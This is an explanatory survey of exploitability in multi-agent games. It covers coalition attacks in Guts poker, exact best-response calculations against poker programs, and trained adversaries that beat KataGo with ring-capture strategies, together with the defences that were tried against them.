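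An arrangement with the lowest coalition exploitability always exists, but it can be hard to find. Liu and colleagues prove that even approximating it is NP-hard when the number of players is large. This is true even if every coalition has one member, because finding the most stable arrangement is harder than finding one that is stable enough. The difficulty depends on the treewidth, t, which measures how many players' choices must be considered together. Their algorithm takes time proportional to A^(t+1), among other factors, where A is the number of actions per player. With 30 players and two actions each, this factor is 4 if the links between players form a simple tree and about a billion if everyone's choices interact, as they can in a free-for-all. Under a standard conjecture in computer science, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth.

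Liu and colleagues also considered counting only deviations from which every member gains, as Aumann did. Approximating the best arrangement by that standard is NP-hard, even in small games where the average-gain version is easy to solve. They chose the average partly because it can be computed, and it may not be the best description of how groups behave.

They then tested four standard learning algorithms. Each player ran a separate copy, which shifted that player's choices towards those that would have scored well in the past. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all four learned mutual defection. In Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt a stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. All four algorithms settled on hares. From there, a hunter who switches to stag alone loses 0.4, but if both switch together, each gains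 0.5.

In a set of small games with random payoffs, Liu and colleagues took the arrangements in which no single player can gain by deviating alone and picked the one with the lowest coalition exploitability. Its exploitability was close to the lowest possible for any arrangement, while all four learning algorithms did substantially worse. Protection against individuals was therefore largely compatible with protection against groups in these games. The algorithms missed the better arrangements because their training didn't reward finding them.

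In larger random games, where each player's payoff was a sum of separate interactions with other players, the coalition exploitability of the learned strategies rose as the researchers added players, and then as they added actions and interactions to games of 30 players. They considered coalitions of at most two. Some of the rise with more players may reflect the larger choice of pairs, since the measure uses only the most profitable one. The algorithms worked on explicit payoff tables without neural networks, so the trend may not hold for agents trained by deep reinforcement learning.

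### One player against a coalition in Guts

Guts is a real poker game, and mathematicians have worked out what a coalition can win at it. Everyone puts an ante into the pot, looks at their cards and, on a signal, either holds or drops. A player who holds alone takes the pot and ends the game. If several hold, the best hand takes the pot, the others who held each put an amount equal to it into a new pot, and everyone plays for that. If nobody holds, they deal again.

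*Game-Theoretic Analysis of Guts Poker* (Castronova, Chen and Zumbrun, 2023) replaces the cards with a random number between 0 and 1 for each player. A strategy is then a threshold above which the player holds. With three players, holding above 1/√2, or about 0.707, is a Nash equilibrium if everyone does it. It is also the only strategy that breaks even or better against any two opponents who use the same threshold as each other. Finding a pair with different thresholds that beats this strategy is therefore enough to prove that one player can't avoid losing to a coalition.

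One such pair has a partner who always holds and another who holds only above about 0.913. Neither sees the other's hand. The plan works partly because the cautious partner often drops. If the target drops too, the bold partner takes the pot alone, whereas two partners who both held would only win money from each other and have to play again. By Castronova and colleagues' formulas, a target at 0.707 loses about 0.11 antes in the first round of play. If the pair repeats the plan until the game ends, the target loses about 0.17 antes in total.

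A target that expected this plan could beat it by changing its threshold, so a coalition that wants a guaranteed profit has to mix plans. Buck and colleagues calculated the best mixture numerically. About 86% of the time both partners hold above 0.68, and the rest of the time one always holds while the other holds above 0.86. The target's best reply is to hold above about 0.64, which still loses 1.3% of an ante. A player who adopts that threshold does nearly as well as possible against any pair. The equilibrium threshold, which protects against every individual deviation, can lose about 13 times as much.

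Buck and colleagues extended the calculation to larger tables, with all the other players in a coalition against one target. The last column below shows the coalition's winnings divided by its number of members.

| Coalition size | Target's loss (% of an ante) | Gain per member (% of an ante) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 11.8 | 0.8 |

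A curve fitted to these results levels off at a loss of about 16%. For coalitions of more than five, the researchers allowed only plans in which all but one member use the same threshold, so the true losses could be higher. The gain per member peaks at around five members, while the target's loss keeps growing. A measure based on average gain, such as coalition exploitability, would therefore make the five-player coalition look like the greatest threat, although the target loses nearly twice as much to a coalition of fifteen.

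Castronova and colleagues prove that a coalition of all the other players can win at a table of any size. They expect the same result for the game with real cards but haven't proved it. The advantage depends on outnumbering the target. When Buck and colleagues simulated two pairs playing against each other, neither pair could force a profit.

A small change to the rules can remove the coalition's advantage. Under the "Weenie rule", if everyone drops, the player with the best hand has to match the pot. Buck and colleagues prove that in the three-player version, a player who holds only hands above 1/√3, or about 0.577, can't lose on average to any pair. They found the same result numerically for four and five players, with the corresponding thresholds. Whether a policy can be safe from groups depends on the game as well as on the agent. A better policy would fix an agent that loses to a coalition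 under the Weenie rule, but in ordinary Guts the losing agent may already be playing as well as anyone could.

### Coalitions that break up and coalitions that accept losses

A coalition's best plan may not suit all its members. In the Guts plan that beats the equilibrium threshold, the bold partner gains about 0.51 antes in the first round and the cautious partner loses about 0.40, according to the payoff formulas. The pair gains overall, but the cautious partner would do better by abandoning the plan and holding more often. The partners can swap roles from game to game or split their winnings, but both arrangements require trust.

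Buck and colleagues found that such coalitions don't form by themselves. When they simulated three players learning by fictitious play, all three settled at the equilibrium threshold. Two players who cared about their joint winnings but chose their strategies separately settled there too. The researchers conjecture that a pair can't guarantee a profit at Guts without a shared source of randomness. An agent with a fixed threshold of 0.707 would still be vulnerable, because one partner can always hold and the other can hold only above 0.913, which requires no randomising.

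In other games, members of the group have no reason to leave it. If Ann breaks her agreement with Ben and shows tails against the random program, her average falls from a gain of 0.5 to a loss of 0.5. Buck and colleagues also devised a symmetric three-player game in which independent learners, starting from random strategies, always reached a result where two players each won 1 a round and the third lost 2. Either winner would drop to zero by changing strategy alone. The learners made no agreement and did not communicate, so an agent could lose to what looks like a conspiracy when each player is only pursuing its own winnings.

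Coalition exploitability also misses harm that a group inflicts at a loss to itself. Suppose an agent in Stag Hunt always hunts stags with a partner who does the same. Both get 1, the most the game offers, so no coalition can gain and coalition exploitability is zero. If the partner switches to hares, the partner's payoff falls by 0.2 and the agent's falls by 0.9. Someone who wanted to embarrass the agent's developer, or to drive the agent out of a market, might accept that smaller loss. In games with more players, the measure can also overstate how much a coalition exploits the agent, because the coalition's gains may come from bystanders.

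To measure harm directly, a tester can ignore the group's own payoffs and calculate how far it could push down the agent's:

harm to agent k = E[ U_k(a) ] − min over S in 𝒮, and over â_S, of E[ U_k(â_S, a₋S) ]

where 𝒮 now contains only coalitions that exclude the agent. In the Stag Hunt example the result is 0.9. If the agent can adapt and the coalition includes all the other players, the problem becomes a team game of the kind von Stengel and Koller studied, with the team's payoff set to the opposite of the agent's. Basilico and colleagues point out that the same calculation gives the worst punishment a group can threaten in a repeated game. Players who will meet an agent many times may willingly take a loss now if the threat of punishment makes it behave as they want later.

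## Exact calculation in poker and other small games

In a small enough game, a computer can calculate the best response to a fixed policy exactly, so finding the policy's weakness doesn't depend on an exploiter's success. Since 2011, researchers have been able to do this for one form of poker that people actually play. Their results show that a program's tournament rank can be a poor guide to its exploitability.

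### Working back through the game tree

A game tree has a branch for every card the dealer might deal and every action a player might take. To find a best response, the computer starts at the ends of the tree, where the payoffs are known, and works backwards. At random deals and the fixed program's decisions, it averages the values of the branches, weighted by their probabilities. At the exploiter's decisions, it picks the action with the highest value. The exploiter can't see the program's cards, so it must choose the same action in all situations that look the same to it. Game theorists call such a group of situations an information set.

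Suppose, as an invented example, that a program holds a king or a jack with equal probability and its opponent always holds a queen. Each puts in one chip. If the program checks, the higher card wins. If it bets another chip, the opponent must call or fold. The program always bets with a king and bets with a jack half the time, so it bets a king in 50% of hands and a jack in 25%. The opponent's options are worth:

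- calling a bet: −2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = −0.5
- folding to a bet: −1 × 0.75 = −0.75

Calling is better. The opponent also wins one chip in the 25% of hands where the program checks a jack, so the best response averages −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, and the program earns 0.25. The program could guarantee 1/3 of a chip by betting only a third of its jacks, so its exploitability is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. A calculation that assumed the opponent could fold to kings and call jacks would wrongly give the opponent a profit of 0.25.

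This method visits every state of the game once, which takes too long for most games people play. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) considers two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and the rules fix the size of every bet. This game has 9.17 × 10^17 states, so a computer that processed three billion a second would need about ten years.

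They cut this to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72, by exploiting the structure of poker. Their program follows what an onlooker could see and handles all 1,326 possible private hands together, rather than following each combination of hidden cards separately. This lets it reuse each query to the opponent's strategy, for an estimated 110-fold speedup. Sorting hands by strength made the payoffs 7.7 times faster to calculate, and merging deals that differ only in suit shrank the tree 21.5-fold. The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent pieces. The answer is still exact, but a game without such regularities would not allow the same savings.

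### When tournament winners are easy to exploit

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind, or milliblinds, per hand. The big blind is the larger of two forced bets, and in two-player poker the other player puts in half as much. Someone who always folds therefore loses 1,000 milliblinds in one position and 500 in the other, an average of 750. Professionals aim to win at least 50 milliblinds per hand.

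Johanson and colleagues calculated the exploitability of several programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, was exploitable for 300 milliblinds. Hyperborean, which lost to Rockhopper by only 3 milliblinds, was exploitable for 135. PULPO, which never randomised, was exploitable for 399 but won a separate event scored on total winnings against all entrants. Its developers had accepted higher exploitability in return for larger profits from weak opponents.

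Most of these programs played equilibrium strategies for a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical. Johanson and colleagues found that training longer on the simplified game could make a program more exploitable in the full game. Exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly, while exploitability in the simplified game kept falling, so a developer who measured only the simplified game would have missed the rise.

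The exact figures assume an opponent who knows the program's whole strategy. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent without this knowledge was unlikely to win even the 135 milliblinds available against Hyperborean. Players who pooled their hands might get closer to that amount.

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program first announced in 2015 that lowered that ceiling almost to zero. Cepheus used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays itself and keeps a running total, at each decision, of how much better each action would have done than its actual play. It then chooses actions with higher totals more often. The new version reset negative totals to zero, so an action that had looked bad could return as soon as it proved useful. After 68.5 days and 900 core-years of computing, Cepheus was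 exploitable for 0.986 milliblinds.

Bowling and colleagues regard limit hold'em as essentially solved because a lifetime of play could not reliably reveal so small a weakness. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of one hand is about 5 big blinds, so luck alone could hide an average gain of

1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds, or 1 milliblind.

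A hundred people who each played a lifetime of hands and pooled the results could detect a gain ten times smaller than one person could. But each of them would still earn less than 1 milliblind a hand from knowing about the weakness. Visitors to Cepheus's website could inspect its strategy as well as play against it. Cepheus won an average of 87 milliblinds a hand from the top fifth of players with at least 500 games.

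Cepheus also gave the researchers a nearly perfect opponent for older programs from the same university.

| Program | Exploitability (milliblinds) | Average loss to Cepheus (milliblinds) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

The losses have margins of error of about 2.5 milliblinds, so some neighbouring results are too close to rank. The 2009 program's exploitability, however, was calculated exactly. It was 65% higher than its predecessor's, but the program's results against Cepheus showed no sign of this. Its developers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed finer distinctions between hands but gave no guarantee about the worst case. An equilibrium strategy like Cepheus's doesn't adjust to exploit an opponent's weaknesses,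 so even a very exploitable program may lose to it only slowly.

### No-limit poker and the local best response

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips. The competition version has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many for an exact calculation. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) therefore introduces local best response, an exploiter that looks only one action ahead.

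The exploiter starts by treating all the hands the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it checks how often the program would have acted that way with each hand and updates the probabilities. It then estimates the value of each possible bet on the assumption that nobody bets again. If the exploiter doesn't owe any chips, the value of betting a is

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × a]

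where f is the chance that the program folds and w is the exploiter's chance of winning if it doesn't. With 10 chips in the pot, a bet of 10, f = 0.5 and w = 0.4, the bet is worth 6 chips. Checking with the same 40% chance of winning would be worth 4, so the exploiter bets.

Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs, including the second- and third-placed entrants from 2016. At its best settings, the exploiter won an average of at least 3,300 milliblinds a hand from each program. Folding every hand would have lost less than a quarter as much. Yet fewer than 24 milliblinds a hand had separated the top three programs in their matches with one another. Act1, the least exploitable of the four, had lost its match to Slumbot. Lisý and Bowling did not test the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, but expected it to be highly exploitable too.

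These figures are lower bounds, and they depend heavily on how the exploiter played. Against Hyperborean 2013, the exploiter won 619 milliblinds a hand when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in every round. It won 5,062 when it only checked or called for the first two rounds and then used the same bet sizes. Betting early had made Hyperborean fold before much money was in the pot.

Another program distinguished every hand but was trained with only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all the player's chips. The exploiter lost 536 milliblinds a hand when limited to those bets, although an exact best response would have won 90. When it could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403. Most of the program's known weakness was therefore to bets left out of its training.

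### Three or more players

The same backward calculation finds the best response to the other players' fixed policies when there are more than two players, but finding an equilibrium is much harder. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, explain that counterfactual regret minimisation is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. In other games, it still does as well on average as the best single strategy in hindsight, but the players' combined strategies may not form an equilibrium.

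Even an agent that knows an equilibrium may not benefit from playing it. Brown and Sandholm wrote that it was "not clear that playing such an equilibrium strategy would be wise". Their example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose points on a ring and each wants to be far from the others. If three players choose hours on a clock face, then 12, 4 and 8 are an equilibrium, and so are 1, 5 and 9, and 2, 6 and 10. But if each player follows a different equilibrium, they could choose 12, 5 and 10. The players at 10 and 12 are then two hours apart instead of four, so they lose out even though everyone has played part of an equilibrium and nobody has colluded.

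Equilibrium strategies can still do well in practice. In *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) tested an agent that played an exact equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker, a miniature game with four cards and one round of betting. It won more than any of ten agents from a class project. This result describes average performance against those agents and doesn't establish what two cooperating opponents could win.

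Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's program for six-player no-limit hold'em, was not guaranteed to play an equilibrium strategy either. It learned by self-play and then recalculated its strategy during each hand, without adapting to particular opponents. Brown and Sandholm said they aimed to beat elite professionals consistently. In 10,000 hands over 12 days, one copy of Pluribus played at tables with five professionals and won an average of 48 milliblinds a hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second test, five copies played against one professional at a time and won an average of 32 milliblinds a hand, with a standard error of 15.

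The match rules barred most coordination. According to Brown and Sandholm's supplementary notes, the organisers asked the professionals "to not intentionally collude with any player", which poker forbids anyway. They also asked them not to mention the experiment to anyone during it, which would have prevented them from sharing what they had learned between sessions. The professionals played under aliases. Their prize money came from a fixed pool, so winning more from Pluribus as a group would not have raised their total pay. In the other test, the copies of Pluribus couldn't deliberately collude because they had no information about who their opponents were.

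Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, argued that thousands of hands had given the experts ample time to find weaknesses. The experts could identify Pluribus at the table, so each could study it, but the rules required them to do so alone. Facebook AI also acknowledged that poker offers little opportunity to communicate and collude, and that the same approach might fail in other settings. The matches are good evidence that Pluribus could beat strong players acting separately, but they didn't test it against players working together.

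### Exact results in 2026

Researchers still use exact calculation mainly for small games. *StratFormer* (2026) uses two-player Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets, to study agents that adapt to their opponents. Adapting is risky because a best response to one opponent can be highly exploitable if the agent has misjudged that opponent. *NashDreamer* tests agents that learn a model of the game, but calculates their exploitability on the real game tree so that errors in the learned model can't distort the measurement.

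Exact calculation can also show that a new feature makes a program easier to exploit. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* describes using a language model to improve the code of game-playing programs. One new component guessed an opponent's hidden cards from their actions. Adding it raised average exploitability in Leduc poker from 0.907 to 1.207, because a worst-case opponent can act in ways that make the guesses wrong.

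With three players, exact methods can solve only much smaller games. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) improved an exact method that had failed to solve the full four-card version of three-player Kuhn poker in 24 hours. The improved method solved it in 1.1 seconds but could not solve the five-card version in eight hours. The five-card game has only 20 information sets per player, while two-player limit hold'em, which Bowling and colleagues nearly solved, has about 3 × 10^14 in all.

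*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) therefore looked for approximate equilibria. Its method repeatedly adjusts all the strategies slightly to reduce their NashConv. In the five-card game, counterfactual regret minimisation did very well for several hundred rounds and then got significantly worse, while the new method improved almost steadily. In the six-card game, the older methods did better throughout. Starting with fictitious play and then switching to the new method gave the best results, bringing exploitability well below 0.0001. Three-player Leduc poker was too large for the method to store in memory.

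Ganzfried's measure lets only one player switch, so, as in the coin game, a score of zero would not rule out a profitable plan for two. In these small games, a tester could calculate the worst pair for a fixed agent. If the partners can see each other's cards, they can be treated as a single player with more information, and one backward pass finds their best plan. If they can only agree on a plan beforehand, each partner's best action depends on what the other would do with cards the first can't see, so one pass isn't enough. The tester would have to fix a complete plan for one partner, calculate the response from the other that maximizes their joint winnings, and repeat this for every possible plan. In four-card, three-player Kuhn poker, each player has 16 information sets with two actions each, so the tester would have to try 2^16 = 65,536 plans, which a computer can do easily. Each extra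 card in the deck multiplies that number by 16.

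## Trained adversaries in two-player games

Go is far too large for the exact calculations that work in poker, so researchers look for a Go program's weaknesses by training another agent only to beat a fixed version of that program. This agent is called a trained adversary. One such adversary beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in 97% of games at a setting where KataGo plays far better than any human.

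### How the training works

In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play to compete with each other. The adversaries could only act as ordinary opponents, without tampering with what the robots observed. They often won by provoking small changes in the robots' movements. But the robots were worse than humans at their tasks, so better agents might not have had the same problem.

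Timbers and colleagues gave their exploiter the kind of search that strong board-game programs use. It beat a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, in 90% of Go games when AlphaZero played without search and in 65% when AlphaZero searched 800 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that this copy played at a level between that of a top-300 human player and slightly above that of the best human.

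For their own attack on KataGo, Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches:

1. Freeze the target. KataGo's network stays the same throughout, as it does in a program that people download. The attacker can run the network on any position but can't look inside it.
2. Let the adversary play the target. The adversary starts with random settings and a much smaller network, with 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40.
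3. Train only on the adversary's moves. An adversary that also trained on KataGo's moves would learn to imitate KataGo instead of beating it.
4. Use the target's own network to predict its replies.
5. Raise the target's strength in stages.

The fourth step changes how the adversary searches. Strong Go programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each added position counts as a visit, so "4,096 visits" means that the program examines about 4,096 positions before it moves. To decide where to add the next one, the search repeatedly follows the move c with the highest value of

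V(c) + α × P(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the network's average estimate of the positions examined after move c, and P(c) is the probability the network assigns to c. N is the number of visits to the current position, n(c) is the number that went to c, and α controls how widely the search explores. The second term shrinks as c receives more visits, which leads the search to try other moves.

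In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict the opponent's moves, because the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary's network would predict KataGo's moves poorly, so on KataGo's turns the adversary's search draws a move from KataGo's network instead. This predicts KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays without search and underestimates its strength otherwise. The adversary could run KataGo's full search at each of these turns, but that would multiply the compute by KataGo's number of visits, and using the network alone usually worked well enough.

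The fifth step gives the adversary opponents it can sometimes beat. The adversary first played an early, weak KataGo network without search, and moved on to a later network whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the latest network, it played KataGo with search, at two visits per move, then four, and eventually 131,072. In these later stages, it had to win 75% of its games before advancing.

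A stronger Go player would also beat KataGo, so a high win rate alone doesn't prove that the adversary has found a particular weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore checked how much computation the adversary needed and whether players weaker than KataGo could beat it.

### Two ways to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. The game ends when both players pass.

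The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, a setting at which KataGo is roughly as strong as a weak professional. It secured one corner and left stray stones in territory that KataGo otherwise controlled. Human players would agree at the end of the game that such stones were dead and remove them. The computer rules in these tests don't include that step, so the territory around the stray stones scored no points until KataGo captured them. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points.

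In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted an average lead of 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

Wang and colleagues had turned off KataGo's options for human-style play, and KataGo had trained under the rules they used at least as often as under any others. Both facts count against the suggestion, made by some people, that KataGo was following human scoring customs. An older KataGo network, also without search, lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves and passed when passing would win.

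Training this adversary took about 20 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attack was also easy to stop. It no longer worked when KataGo used 32 visits per move, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games after the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. But the ban made KataGo lose stones in some positions where passing was the only move that would have kept them.

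The researchers then trained a second adversary against the modified program and found a much more serious weakness. This adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo is strong and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it, which usually decides the game.

| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Games | Adversary's win rate |
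|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two results are for the modified KataGo and the last two for the ordinary version, which lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 83%. Ten million visits is already impractical for most purposes, because one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

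Training the adversary took about 2,220 GPU-days, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo by the original estimate. Tseng and colleagues later estimated that KataGo's training used more computing, which lowers the share to 10%. A version of the adversary trained with just over half of those 2,220 GPU-days already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

A Go expert on the team analysed one game in detail. KataGo was winning by move 9. The adversary started its inner group around move 20 and spent more than 100 moves closing in on the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, KataGo's network typically estimated a 99% chance of winning until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it.

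David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that the network may count the same liberties several times when a group forms a ring, because information about the group spreads from stone to stone and can travel all the way round. This would make the group look safer than it is. The researchers found evidence that the ring itself matters. In one position, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring without altering who was winning or which moves were best, yet many versions of KataGo then evaluated the board very differently.

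### From a program to human players

The adversary that beat KataGo was a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat both it and the earlier passing adversary. The researchers also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, the server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary was at a slight disadvantage against humans because it still predicted that they would play like KataGo. But its results also fell sharply against some other versions of KataGo, so a better model of humans probably wouldn't have helped much.

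Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs playing at a superhuman level. These win rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves.

Human players were much more successful at using the attack against other bots. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to set up the ring without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that someone else ran. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when they used 100,000 visits per move.

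Other players then used rings to beat more programs, including FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent. An attacker can therefore find a weakness in a program that anyone can download and exploit it in one that only its developer can inspect. Pelrine could use the adversary's strategy because it was a general plan that people could understand and adapt. A memorised sequence of moves would have failed as soon as a program replied differently.

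### Why more search was not enough

Searching every line to the end of the game would prevent all mistakes, but KataGo has to stop much earlier and use its network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe, every line that ends before the capture looks good, and the search reveals the danger only when it gets close to the capture.

The network's error also affects which lines the search examines. In the formula above, V(c) and P(c) both come from the network, so a move that would save the ring gets few visits if the network gives it a low value and a low probability. The number of lines also grows quickly as the search looks further ahead. In a simplified search that considers three moves at each turn, looking six moves ahead means examining 3^6 = 729 lines, and looking eight ahead means examining 3^8 = 6,561.

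The adversary learned to set deeper traps because it trained against KataGo as KataGo's search was increased. In 25 wins over KataGo with little search, KataGo's last chance to avoid defeat came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 wins over KataGo with ten million visits, it came 8.4 moves before the capture on average.

More search helped in many positions. Wang and colleagues chose ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, returned to the last position in each game from which it could have won, and let it search longer. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

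They then took five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits for each. It still chose a losing move every time. A billion visits is about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other, so extra computing alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's self-play training. By May 2023, the original adversary could win none of 50 games against the new network, even at 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. The defence had increased the training the attack needed, since a similar amount from scratch had produced a 94% win rate against the undefended network.

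Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. In each case they let the defence improve and then trained a new adversary against it, because a real attacker could do the same.

Against KataGo's December 2023 network, one adversary still won with rings, but a new one used a different trick. KataGo let it capture two stones and then needed to capture one back. That recapture would have repeated an earlier board position, which Go forbids, so a dead group of the adversary's came back to life. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives a signal marking the moves that the rule forbids.

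Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the first adversary's win rate had dropped from 91% to zero at 512 visits, and the second's from 65% to 3% at 4,096. The researchers then fine-tuned an older adversary for 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computing used to train the new KataGo network. The fine-tuned adversary learned to build a larger, more elongated ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

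The second defence trained KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds. But the last adversary won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits, and an adversary that hadn't taken part in the nine rounds won 81% at 512 visits. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With equal search, the original network won 66% of games against the defended one.

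The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo and many other Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up their evaluation from small neighbouring areas of the board. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid the error if convolution was the cause. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch, and it played at the level of top humans when given enough search. The original ring adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A fine-tuned version won 78% at 65,536 visits, so convolution was not the only cause of the error.

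| Defended program | Attack | Target's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Blocked recapture | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
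| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the training of any older adversary that the new one started from. A share below 100% is informative because an attacker with as much compute as the target's training used could train another copy of the target and win half the games. The transformer's figure is so high because the transformer had little training. Fine-tuning the adversary took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer, so this attack was not especially compute-efficient.

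The defences worked best against attacks that KataGo had already faced. To a human player, the new rings look much like the old ones, and the same counter works against them, which is to capture the small group inside before the adversary captures the ring. KataGo apparently learned to handle particular versions of the trap but not this general counter.

Training on many more attacks might eventually close the gap, but finding them takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less computing, or updating the target while adversaries are still learning to beat it. The second approach would remove the fixed target that all these attacks relied on.

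The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024. The project was just starting to release networks with a larger design, which the tests didn't cover. *ResTNet*, a paper from later that year, combined convolution with a transformer. The hybrid beat a convolutional network of similar size and handled ring positions better, but it still misjudged some of them.

### Putting exploiters into training

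Three years before the attacks on KataGo, DeepMind tried to prevent this kind of failure in AlphaStar, its program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, by including exploiters in its training league.

*Reinforcement Learning* describes three roles for agents in a league. Main agents, which the developers want to make as strong as possible, play themselves and past versions of every agent in the league. Main exploiters train to beat the main agents. League exploiters train against all past agents, which favours strategies that work against many opponents. The league can match an agent more often with opponents that still beat it.

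A main exploiter is a trained adversary rewarded for finding rare strategies that self-play tends to miss. Its target, the main agent, then trains against those strategies. The method is still limited by how many exploiters there are, how long they train and what they happen to find.

Researchers later tried the same approach in the fighting game Street Fighter. *FightLadder* (2024), which introduced the test platform, reported that both learned exploiters and human players could beat every agent it trained. *Reinforcement Learning* gives detailed results for five training methods, including these four:

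- Independent training, in which each agent plays only its current opponent.
- Fictitious self-play, in which it plays all its opponent's past versions equally often.
- Policy-space response oracles, in which it plays a mixture of past versions that forms an equilibrium among them.
- League training, with one main agent, two league exploiters and one main exploiter on each side.

The researchers trained separate agents for the left and right sides of the screen. They froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

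| Training method | Elo rating (left / right) | New exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

On the left side, league training produced a much better player without making it noticeably harder to exploit. The league agent's rating was 600 points above the independently trained agent's, so by the Elo formula it should score about 97% against that agent. But a new exploiter's win rates against the two agents differed by only two percentage points, which is well within the variation between training runs.

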